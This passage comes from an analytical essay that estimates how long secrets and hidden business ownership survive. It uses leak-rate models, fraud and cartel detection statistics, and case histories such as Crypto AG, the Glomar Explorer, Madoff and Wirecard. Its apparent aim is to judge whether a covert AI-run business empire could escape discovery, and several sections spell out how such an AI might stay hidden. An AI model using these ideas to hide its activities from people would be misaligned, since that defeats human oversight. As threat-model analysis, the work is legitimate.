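Grimes calculates a leak rate from the headcounts and durations by assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The rate is then roughly 0.69 divided by the number of person-years. PRISM's 30,000 people and six years make 180,000 person-years, which gives about four in a million per person per year. The 50% is a convention. If PRISM had only a 10% chance of being exposed within six years, the true rate was less than a sixth of Grimes's figure.

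He uses the lowest of the three rates, about four in a million, as the best case for conspirators. At that rate an average person would keep a secret for nearly 245,000 years. Robbins points to the existence of gossip as evidence that people are less discreet than this.

The best case rules out much less than Grimes suggests. He writes in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but at a rate of four in a million, a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure. He reaches his stricter conclusion by setting the acceptable risk at 5%, which allows about 2,500 people for five years or 125 for a century. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the philosopher Ryan Ross calculates that a smaller conspiracy, of 100 people, would need about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

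Even for a small group, the estimated risk depends heavily on which scandal the leak rate comes from. A secret held by 20 people for 20 years has a 0.2% chance of leaking at the PRISM rate and a 9% chance at the FBI rate, which is about 60 times the PRISM rate.

### Why the true rate could be higher

Grimes counted entire workforces as conspirators, although he knew that most of the NSA's staff had probably never heard of PRISM. He wanted a lower limit on the leak rate, and a larger headcount gives a lower rate. Robbins thinks the real number of insiders could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 insiders, the PRISM rate would be 409 in a million, and with 30 it would be about one in 250. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about the faulty methods, the rate for that case would be about one in 230.

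So four in a million is a rate per employee. It may be reasonable for a whole workforce, but applying it to a few lawyers and administrators who know the secret would make them look far more reliable than the evidence warrants.

In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* (2019), the philosopher M R. X. Dentith criticises the headcounts for a different reason, because none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst discovered what others were doing and objected to it, so their cases don't measure how often conspirators talk. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), Hagen defends Grimes a little on this point, because all three worked in or for the organisations concerned and were better placed than the public to find out.

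An estimate that counted only the people who were in on these secrets from the start would have missed all three people who revealed them. This matters more than the arithmetic for a covert business. In a business empire, the comparable person would be a bookkeeper or engineer who began as an unwitting worker and then noticed something.

### Why the true rate could be lower

Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, so his three examples are subject to selection bias, which can greatly inflate a leak rate. Imagine 100 secrets, each with 100 insiders. Over ten years, ten of them leak, after five years on average, and the other 90 stay secret. A researcher who knows only about the ten leaked secrets counts ten leaks in 5,000 person-years, or one per 500. Counting all 100 secrets gives ten leaks in 95,000 person-years, or one per 9,500, so the researcher's figure is 19 times too high.

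Grimes acknowledges this problem but thinks his other assumptions are cautious enough to outweigh it. He also points out that even fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, have come out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed secret, so it can't show that exposed secrets are typical. Ross argues that a larger collection of exposed cases wouldn't help, because the people keeping the surviving secrets may be more careful or face harsher punishments for talking. He doesn't think an experiment could settle the matter either. It would need dishonest volunteers who faced ruin if they talked, and no ethics board would approve that.

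An earlier start date can also lower the estimated leak rate. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes counts from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen objects that it was unethical from the beginning, and that its ethics have no bearing on how long people kept quiet about it. Counting all 40 years would lower the rate to 2.6 in a million. Dating the FBI's secret from the opening of its laboratory in 1932 would lower that rate to 21 in a million, although Grimes reasonably doubts that anyone knew about the problems so early.

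Hagen also argues that if 6,700 people could keep Tuskegee secret for 40 years, nobody can safely dismiss a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age. Tuskegee is weaker evidence against the model than he thinks. At Grimes's best-case rate, a group that large has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so a single example is not surprising. Tuskegee was also probably not a secret in the usual sense, since the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout.

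Counting whole workforces and counting only exposed secrets therefore distort the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The PRISM rate could be 100 times too low because of the headcount and 19 times too high because of selection, or the sizes of the two errors could be swapped. Corporate fraud offers somewhat better evidence, because there are many more cases and investigators have often established who knew.

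One objection to Grimes's headcounts is that a conspiracy might tell only a few members of each organisation. In his 2021 paper, he replies that this would fail in medicine, because scientists check each other's claims and would find the fraud unless they were all in on it. That is a fair defence against theories about vaccines, but it doesn't apply to companies, because no outside researchers routinely check a company's account of who owns it.

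### When people talk and nothing happens

The history of Grimes's own cases suggests that a leak isn't always enough to expose a secret, although he assumes it is. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. The public took little notice until Snowden produced documents. A group of Black professionals sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing came of it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before anyone acted.

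The model can account for this with one more number, the chance that a disclosure convinces someone who can act on it. If each insider talks at a rate of 0.01 a year but only one disclosure in five is effective, the rate of effective disclosures is 0.002 a year. The largest group with a risk under 10% over five years then rises from two people to ten. Grimes's rate of four in a million already leaves out failed disclosures, because he measured the time until the public learned the truth, so the same discount should not be applied to it.

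### When insiders are unequal

The basic formula uses the same leak rate for everyone. If insiders differ, N·r becomes the sum of their individual rates. Suppose 19 of 20 insiders each have a rate of 0.0005 per year, and the last, who drinks and has fallen out with the others, has a rate of 0.05. The chance of a leak within five years is then 26%. The last insider accounts for 84% of the combined rate, and without that person the chance would be less than 5%.

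Administrators, nominee directors and unwitting workers therefore each need their own leak rate. The rate for unwitting workers may be close to zero, but the risk can still add up across many of them. Five thousand unwitting workers at four in a million contribute as much risk as 20 insiders at one in 1,000.

### When insiders influence each other

The formula also assumes that each person's decision to talk is independent of everyone else's. Ross objects that senior conspirators can threaten junior ones, so that the juniors stay silent as long as the seniors do. In the extreme case, 20 people who always acted together would be no more likely to leak than one person. At a rate of 0.001 over five years, their risk would be 0.5% instead of 9.5%.

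Leaks can also encourage other leaks. This raises the chance that a first leak eventually exposes the secret, though not the chance of a first leak. Suppose each leak has a 20% chance of exposing the secret, and each one that fails has a 50% chance of prompting another insider to leak. The chance that a first leak eventually leads to exposure then rises from 20% to 33%.

Grimes also considers the possibility that conspirators become more likely to talk when they see others disappear. If the group halves every five years while each remaining member's leak rate doubles, the overall risk under his corrected formula grows almost exactly as it would have if nobody had disappeared.

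### When nobody knows the leak rate

Averaging the widely differing estimates of the leak rate and putting the result into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose 20 insiders have to keep a secret for five years, and their leak rate is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The secret has a 99% chance of surviving at the lower rate and a 37% chance at the higher one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, 68%. Using the average rate, 0.00505, gives only 60%.

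| Length of time | Chance of survival, allowing for both rates | Chance of survival, using the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 68% | 60% |
| 10 years | 56% | 36% |

The gap arises because the high rate can't raise the chance of a leak much further once a leak is already likely, while at the low rate the secret stays safe for a very long time. The average becomes more misleading over longer periods.

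This applies only if the uncertainty is about the whole group, for instance because nobody knows how loyal its members are or how well it punishes talking. If each of the 20 people independently had an even chance of being discreet or indiscreet, the secret would have a 61% chance of lasting five years, almost the same as with the average rate. A group of 20 would then nearly always include several indiscreet people, whereas a uniformly discreet group can keep a secret for decades.

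The longer a secret lasts, the more likely it also is that the group has the low leak rate. If the secret has lasted five years, that probability rises from 50% to 73%, and the secret has an 82% chance of lasting another five. Ross argues that people who have kept a secret for years are likely to go on keeping it, and that a constant leak rate ignores this. Some of that effect would appear even if nobody became more discreet, because the groups that talk easily would already have leaked.

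## How often corporate wrongdoing is exposed and by whom

Economists who study corporate crime have hundreds of exposed cases to draw on, compared with the three exposed secrets Grimes used, and they often know who first brought each case to light. They have also tried to estimate how much wrongdoing is never exposed. Their figures cover fraud and price-fixing, not hidden ownership, but they are the best available starting point for estimating the outside discovery rate.

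### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets came to light between 1996 and 2004. Their study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, was published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers sue almost automatically when a large company's share price plunges. They then removed suits against smaller or foreign companies, suits that judges had dismissed and suits that settled for less than $3 million. Companies almost never admit wrongdoing when they settle, so these "frauds" are serious allegations rather than proven crimes.

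For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure, and it wasn't always the person who became famous for it. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have reasons to stay anonymous. The economists credited them whenever bets against a company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the news broke.

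In 64 of the 216 cases (30%), the company's managers or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
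| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

The shares were slightly different in the 2007 working paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC.

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to protect investors, together exposed only 17% of these frauds. Auditors may do better now, since their share rose from 6% to 24% after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but the later period in the study is short.

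Banks don't appear in the table, even though they see a company's payments. They may still have helped expose some cases, because a bank's reports to the authorities are confidential and could have prompted an investigation without any journalist hearing about them. The figure for employees is also probably too low, since some may have secretly tipped off the reporters who got the credit.

### How much fraud stays hidden

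*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds are never exposed. It uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide similar companies into groups that researchers can compare. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When it collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's clients for other frauds like Enron's.

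The economists counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud. If so, the share of fraud that normally comes to light equals the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

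Their results imply that auditors exposed seven frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.58%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.29. For restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, the ratio is 0.34 after leaving out clerical errors. Combining the two measures, the economists' best estimate is that about one third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They conclude that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

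Broader measures gave higher figures, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases where the SEC took action. The economists trust these less because a new auditor is unlikely to find something like a secret price-fixing agreement.

The true share may be below one third. Some fraud at Andersen's clients surely escaped the extra scrutiny. The Enron scandal also made people more suspicious of every company, including those used to estimate how often fraud is caught in normal times. Dyck and colleagues cite a much lower estimate from a model by Zakolyukina (2018), in which only 6% of accounting manipulation comes to light.

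The true share would be above one third if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other auditors' clients, or if their nervous new auditors restated accounts that Andersen could have defended in good faith. The economists compared the two groups before the collapse on eight measures of misconduct or its warning signs. After adjusting for industry and size, Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded.

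The small number of frauds is a more serious problem. If two of the seven frauds at Andersen's clients had happened at other companies, the estimate would have been 47% rather than 29%. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises the estimate from 29% to 59%, which is no longer clearly different from 100%. The estimate from restatements is much more stable, rising only to 36%, but many restatements are less serious than fraud. One third is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but it is more uncertain than the confidence interval suggests.

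### Price-fixing cartels

Companies in a price-fixing cartel look like competitors but secretly coordinate their prices. Cartels resemble a covert business empire more closely than accounting fraud does, because the secret in both a cartel and a covert empire is a connection between companies.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a cartel in a given year. They based this on how long known cartels had lasted. If cartels last six years on average, for example, about one in six ends each year.

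Other economists have since applied the method elsewhere. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) gives about 13% for the European Union and 10.7% for Spain. A study of more than 200 cartels in developing countries found a rate of 24%.

Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, used a different method, taken from ecology. Ecologists estimate how likely they are to catch an animal by marking and releasing the ones they catch, then counting how many they catch again. Ormosi applied this method to 588 companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels, counting those it caught a second time. The estimated yearly chance of detection was mostly between 10% and 20%.

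Harrington and Wei (2017) point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that the figures based on duration give the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including a quarrel among its members. Many people have misread them as the chance that the authorities catch a cartel. Harrington and Wei estimate the chance of a cartel ending at 17% a year. If 10% of cartels would collapse each year anyway, the authorities would need to catch only about 8% of the rest to reach that total, because 0.90 × 0.92, or about 83%, would survive.

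Harrington and Wei also show that caught cartels need not be unusually short-lived. If all cartels face the same risks, the authorities catch them at random, and the caught ones last as long on average as the rest. Real cartels face different risks, but Harrington and Wei calculate that this distorts the average duration by no more than about 15%. Caught cases can therefore be a good guide to how long conspiracies last, but they provide almost no information about how many are never caught.

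None of these estimates separates exposure by insiders from exposure by outsiders. Many countries let a cartel member that confesses avoid some or all of its punishment, so some of the cartels counted as caught by the authorities were reported by one of their own members.

### Fraud against employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025.

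Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), and tips from outside the organisation exposed about 15%.

The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, but this varied with the seniority of the culprit and the type of fraud.

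| Type of case | Median time to detection |
|---|---|
| Fraud by ordinary employees | 8 months |
| Fraud by managers | 14 months |
| Fraud by owners or executives | 23 months |
| False financial statements | 24 months |

One third of the frauds came to light within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. These figures cover only frauds that were eventually caught.

Detection also means something different in the ACFE cases, because the victim is the employer. Whistleblowers who didn't use a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, and the news media learned of only 1% of the cases. At a company in a covert empire, a worried bookkeeper who told a supervisor might alert the people keeping the secret. The ACFE's detection times for owners and executives are probably its most relevant figures, since they can interfere with the checks that catch everyone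 else.

### Turning the figures into yearly rates

The yearly rate of exposure is the number of exposed frauds divided by the total years they lasted. Dyck and colleagues count 241 securities frauds at large companies, and these frauds lasted 464 years in total, which gives a rate of 0.52 per year. However, this rate covers only frauds that were eventually caught.

An estimated one third of frauds come out. If uncaught frauds last about as long as caught ones, 464 years of caught fraud imply about 1,400 years of fraud in total. Dividing the 241 caught frauds by 1,400 gives a rate of 0.17 exposures per year of fraud. For cases in which the SEC took action, the same calculation with 122 frauds lasting a total of 369 years gives 0.11.

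In the fraud examiners' cases, the median fraud came out after a year, which gives a rate of 0.69 per year if the risk of exposure stays constant. A constant risk fits these cases surprisingly well. At that rate, 12.5% of the frauds would last more than three years, and 13% did.

| Evidence | Rate per year, caught cases only | Rate per year, including uncaught cases |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud at large US companies | 0.52 | 0.17 (range 0.12 to 0.23) |
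| SEC enforcement cases at large US companies | 0.33 | 0.11 (range 0.08 to 0.15) |
| Cartels, ending for any reason | 0.11 to 0.24 | Unknown |
| Fraud against employers, all cases | 0.69 | Unknown |
| Fraud against employers, by owners or executives | 0.36 | Unknown |

The ranges in the last column reflect only the confidence interval for the share of fraud that is exposed. Using Zakolyukina's 6% instead of one third, the rate for accounting manipulation would be about 0.02, so even the low ends of these ranges could be several times too high.

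Insiders exposed 42% of the 216 American cases (employees 12%, managers or boards 30%), and outsiders, including auditors, exposed the other 58%.

| Who exposes the fraud | Rate per year if the total is 0.11 | Rate per year if the total is 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Managers or the board | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| Outsiders | 0.064 | 0.10 |

These rates are for a whole company, not for each person who knows. Nobody counted how many employees knew about each fraud. If it was typically 20, the employee rate is roughly 0.001 per person per year, around 200 times the rate Grimes used as his best case for conspirators. If it was 100, the rate is about 0.0002.

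Outsiders exposed more frauds than insiders did, so a company can't make itself safe just by telling fewer people. At a rate of 0.10 per year, outsiders alone would have a 39% chance of exposing a fraud within five years.

### Whether these rates apply to a hidden owner

A covert empire that cheated its customers or investors would be exposed at something like the rates above, but one that ran honest businesses would give outsiders much less to find. A fraud usually leaves false accounts, and whoever loses money has a reason to complain. A customer who gets the streaming service they paid for loses nothing if its owner is secret. The empire may have lied about its ownership on bank or tax forms, but few people see those, and the lie doesn't make the company's sales figures wrong.

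Authorities catch cartels even when every company's accounts are accurate, which suggests that accurate accounts wouldn't be enough to keep a covert business empire secret. But cartels overcharge their customers, and their members are rivals who can each gain by confessing. Companies with the same hidden owner aren't rivals in this way, and they don't need to raise prices.

Private companies also have fewer people watching them. Short sellers, analysts, outside shareholders, shareholders' lawyers and the SEC mostly follow companies with publicly traded shares. They exposed 63 of the 126 American frauds that outsiders brought to light. Auditors, industry regulators, the media, and clients or competitors exposed the other 63. Without the first group, the outside discovery rate falls by half, from 0.06–0.10 to 0.03–0.05. Many private companies have no outside auditor either, so their rate could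 be even lower.

It is less clear that small companies get away with more. In the Andersen experiment, only 29% of securities fraud at smaller listed companies came out, compared with 47% at large ones. For restatements, the rate was higher at smaller companies (42%) than at large ones (34%). Dyck and colleagues conclude that more fraud goes undetected at small companies, but they attribute the gap in securities fraud mainly to lawyers, who have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

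Fast growth makes secrecy harder. Accountants treat an unusual rise in sales as a warning sign of manipulation, and a widely used score for detecting false accounts includes sales growth. Journalists tend to expose fraud at large companies. The typical company whose fraud they exposed had $11.4 billion in assets, compared with $4.3 billion for all the frauds that came out through employees or outsiders. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the share exposed by the media rose from 13% to almost 24%. Tegmark's Omegas, whose media company grew enormous within months, would have attracted a great deal of attention from accountants and journalists.

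Investigating one company wouldn't always expose the empire, though. An investigator who suspects that the company's sales are invented may find that they are real and stop there. To expose the empire, the investigator would also have to ask who owns the company and then find its connection to the empire's other businesses.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harder it is to notice a hidden owner than a fraud. If it is between two and ten times harder, the rate for a private company falls from about 0.04 to between 0.004 and 0.02. The last row of the table uses that assumption.

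| What the company is hiding | Outside discovery rate per year | Chance of discovery within 5 years | Chance of discovery within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at a large listed company | 0.06 to 0.10 | 26% to 39% | 70% to 86% |
| Fraud at a private company | 0.03 to 0.05 | 14% to 22% | 45% to 63% |
| The owner of an honest private company | 0.004 to 0.02 | 2% to 10% | 8% to 33% |

All these rates are for one company, and an empire would have many. Suppose it has 20 private companies, each with a 0.01 chance per year that outsiders discover it has a hidden owner. On average, outsiders would make such a discovery once every five years. If only one discovery in ten led them to the other companies, the exposure rate for the whole empire would be 0.02 per year. If every discovery did, it would be 0.2, higher than the rate for fraud at a large listed company.

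## Hidden businesses of the past, their insiders and how they ended

Fraud statistics are a poor guide to how long a working business can hide who owns it or what it is for. A few businesses have hidden one or the other, and later investigations showed, at least roughly, who knew. The best documented include two intelligence operations, two financial frauds, and two criminal networks that American prosecutors have charged since 2024.

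### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it from June 1970. The two agencies made sure most customers got machines whose codes they could break. The BND sold its half to the CIA in the 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until it sold the company's assets in 2018. The secret came out in February 2020, after journalists obtained the CIA's own history of the operation and a German counterpart. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, describes what these documents contain.

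The company was a real business, with 180 employees in 1966 and more than 250 by the mid-1970s, when annual sales passed 51 million Swiss francs. Almost none of its staff knew who owned it. After the sale, the only board member who knew was Sture Nyberg, who ran the company. His successors as chief executive, Heinz Wagner and Michael Grupe, also knew, as did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the two agencies recruited in 1979 as scientific adviser. With the founder, Boris Hagelin, that makes five named insiders in 48 years. A few other managers may have known, but the total at any one time was probably two to five people, or 1% to 2% of the staff.

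Some outsiders knew part of the secret but were wrong about who the owners were. The Liechtenstein law firm that fronted for the owners thought it was acting for a German trust company, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The trust company thought the real buyer was the German government's property administration, and neither had heard of CIA involvement. The BND's history records that the owners paid the law firm every year, less for its work than for "their silence and acceptance".

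Far more people knew outside the company than inside it. They included intelligence officers in at least three countries and the head of Motorola, the American electronics company that helped design some of the machines. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, says the owners stayed hidden from all but "a select few individuals", but there is no published count of those individuals.

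The engineers were the hardest people to deceive. Their encryption designs came from outside, supposedly from consultants at Siemens, and they kept finding flaws that their managers wouldn't let them fix. When Wagner hired the electrical engineer Mengia Caflisch in 1978, the NSA complained that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague soon found they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of a scrambled message with the original. She also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't read messages encrypted with it, and the factory built 50 machines that used it before any executive noticed. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was interfering, but the US government was involved too.

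Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, had already suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, and he fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Wagner fired him in 1977. The CIA was furious, because it would rather have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet.

In the same year, a former head of research at Crypto AG, very probably Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into its machines. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, states that the police consulted the army's signals office about this accurate tip. The office wanted to examine a suspect machine but couldn't get one until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. By then the police had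 long since set aside the idea of a criminal investigation.

They got a second chance after Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's best salesmen, in 1992. Buehler knew nothing about the owners or the rigged machines. He spent nine months in custody, until the company paid $1 million that the BND had secretly supplied. Crypto AG then dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. The police interviewed him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any alleged tampering. In May 1995 the police closed the case without establishing who owned the company.

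Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 and could have told them. It was collecting details of the weak machines so that it could read other countries' messages too, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the company. Only the chief and one or two others in the service knew at any given time. In 2017 the head of its successor agency refused to accept even a written note on the subject. Swissinfo reports that the current ministers learned of the affair only in autumn 2019.

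The *Baltimore Sun* exposed part of the NSA's relationship with the company in 1995. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had arrested the salesman, started buying again almost immediately.

The few people inside the company provide little evidence that insiders hardly ever talk, even over 48 years of operation. If three of them knew at any time, they kept the secret for 144 person-years, and even with a leak rate of 0.01 per person per year there is a 24% chance that nobody in such a group would leak. The intelligence officers provide better evidence. If another 100 people knew throughout (a guess), there was one effective leak in roughly 5,000 person-years, or 0.0002 per person per year. That is at the low end of the earlier estimate for employees who know about a fraud.

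Crypto AG is the closest historical match to a covert AI business empire. Unwitting staff ran a real company, while a controller they had never heard of made its most important decisions. Its engineers grew suspicious partly because the products were sabotaged, and an AI could avoid that problem by selling products that weren't. But an AI couldn't count on a friendly intelligence service to mislead the police, or on a government to subsidise the company. Without subsidies, Crypto AG would have gone out of business by the mid-1990s, according to the CIA's history.

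Designs with no apparent source made the engineers suspicious, so the owners had Widman, a respected mathematician, present them as his own work. The CIA called him the "irreplaceable man". An AI with brilliant ideas might also need someone to present them as their own, and that person would probably have to know the whole secret.

### The Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in water more than three miles deep. The CIA decided to raise it in secret, which required an enormous ship and a cover story for building it. In November 1970 the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to act as the owner of the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and to claim that it would mine manganese from the seabed. Hughes was famously secretive, so few people would have expected him to explain the project.

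Most of the people who designed and built the ship believed the mining story, according to Michigan Engineering (2020). John Hollett, who also believed it, became an insider because he did his job well. He was responsible for finding customers for the mining technology, and he thought of approaching the US Navy. This brought him so close to the real project that his boss reprimanded him and the CIA told him the secret, after interviewing his friends and former neighbours.

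The CIA restricted information about the project to "a very small and select group" in the White House and the intelligence agencies, according to *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010). But a former State Department official, in an interview published by ADST (2016), a diplomatic oral-history organisation, recalls that the CIA briefed him and his secretary, and that two of his superiors also had clearance. Some Defense Department officials were cleared too, and five of them recommended cancelling the project in 1972. The contractors who planned the lift also knew, as did much of the crew, who would have recognised that they were lifting a submarine, not manganese. A reasonable guess is that these groups added up to several hundred insiders. The total workforce, including the shipyard, was probably in the thousands.

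The secret lasted a little over four years from Hughes's agreement, and no insider is known to have exposed it. In June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, burglars broke into one of Hughes's offices, and a document connecting him with the CIA and the ship went missing. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* recounts how the search for this document spread the secret. The CIA asked the FBI for help, the FBI asked the Los Angeles police, and by autumn journalists were hearing rumours. The *Los Angeles Times* published the first report, which was partly inaccurate, on 7 February 1975. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) notes that the report relied on stories "circulating among local law enforcement officers".

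President Ford had approved a second mission one day earlier, because the submarine had broken apart during the first and most of it had fallen back to the seabed. The CIA's director persuaded other news organisations to hold the story for several weeks, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it on 18 March. The Soviet Union sent a ship to guard the wreck, and Ford cancelled the mission in June. Two Soviet vessels had watched the first recovery attempt for almost 14 days without realising what it was.

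If 500 people knew for an average of three years, they kept the secret for 1,500 person-years. At a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year, the chance that none of them would have talked is 22%. The case is therefore compatible with that rate, although a lower one fits better.

The ship resembles an AI's front company in that its plausible owner and dull purpose satisfied nearly everyone, including hostile professionals who watched it through binoculars. But it had only one job and didn't have to make money, keep customers or pass audits for decades. A private company also couldn't ask newspaper editors to keep quiet in the national interest.

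### Bernard Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stock-trading firm in New York with roughly 200 employees. On a separate floor, a much smaller staff handled an investment business. It invested almost none of its clients' money, paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, and sent out statements listing trades that had never happened. By December 2008, these statements showed about $65 billion, most of which didn't exist.

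Madoff claimed that he started the fraud in the early 1990s and acted alone. Prosecutors dated it to the 1970s and secured convictions against 15 people, including Madoff. His deputy Frank DiPascali admitted knowing that the trades were fictitious. Five other employees argued at trial that Madoff had fooled them too, but the jury convicted them all in 2014. Madoff's brother Peter pleaded guilty to falsifying records, and the outside accountant who had approved the firm's accounts also pleaded guilty, but both denied knowing that the business was a Ponzi scheme. Between two and 15 people knew, depending on whom one believes.

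None of them exposed it. During the financial crisis, clients asked for about $7 billion back, and Madoff didn't have it. On 10 December 2008 he confessed to his two sons, who worked in the legitimate part of the firm. They reported him, and the FBI arrested him the next morning.

Outsiders had warned about Madoff for years. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud. The most persistent critic was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who first wrote to the SEC in 2000. Without inside information, he showed from published figures that Madoff's returns were practically impossible. JPMorgan Chase, which held the fund's main bank account, told the British authorities in October 2008 that the returns looked too good to be true, but didn't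 tell the American authorities. In 2014 the bank agreed to pay $1.7 billion over its failures.

Much of the work Madoff's accomplices did was clerical, such as producing statements and backdating records, and an AI could do it with fewer people. A Ponzi scheme has to collapse eventually because it owes its clients more every year, but a profitable empire with a hidden owner would not have to collapse for that reason.

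### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, was one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies when it collapsed in June 2020. It had about 5,800 employees, and many of them processed real payments for real shops. Wirecard said much of its profit came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, but prosecutors say that most of this business was invented. Its books listed €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts, but the money couldn't be found.

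Prosecutors say the fraud had begun by 2015. The central suspects are the chief executive, Markus Braun; the chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, who fled and is believed to be in Russia; the former head of accounting; and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the subsidiary in Dubai. Bellenhaus confessed and testified against Braun, who denied the charges at his trial and presented himself as a victim of the others. If Braun was telling the truth, the chief executive of a public company didn't know that much of its business was fictitious. Others helped to produce or approve false documents but may not have understood the whole scheme. Probably between four and 20 people did, or less than half a percent of the staff.

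The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. The newspaper's most important source was Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, who heard from colleagues in 2018 that a finance manager was faking contracts. He started an internal investigation, lost his job and, with his mother's encouragement, gave documents to journalists. The newspaper published its findings in early 2019, and the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the reporters.

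More articles that autumn forced the company to commission a special audit. KPMG, which carried it out, reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify the Asian profits. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years but then refused to sign the next set, and the company filed for insolvency within a week.

A covert AI business empire would also have a large unwitting workforce around a small core. It would have less trouble with auditors if its sales were real, and it wouldn't need to list its shares. Wirecard's listing gave sceptics a way to profit from finding the truth about the company. But it would be hard for the empire to rule out someone like Gill, because any company of that size employs lawyers and accountants to look into problems, and one of them will occasionally do so.

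### The Prince Group

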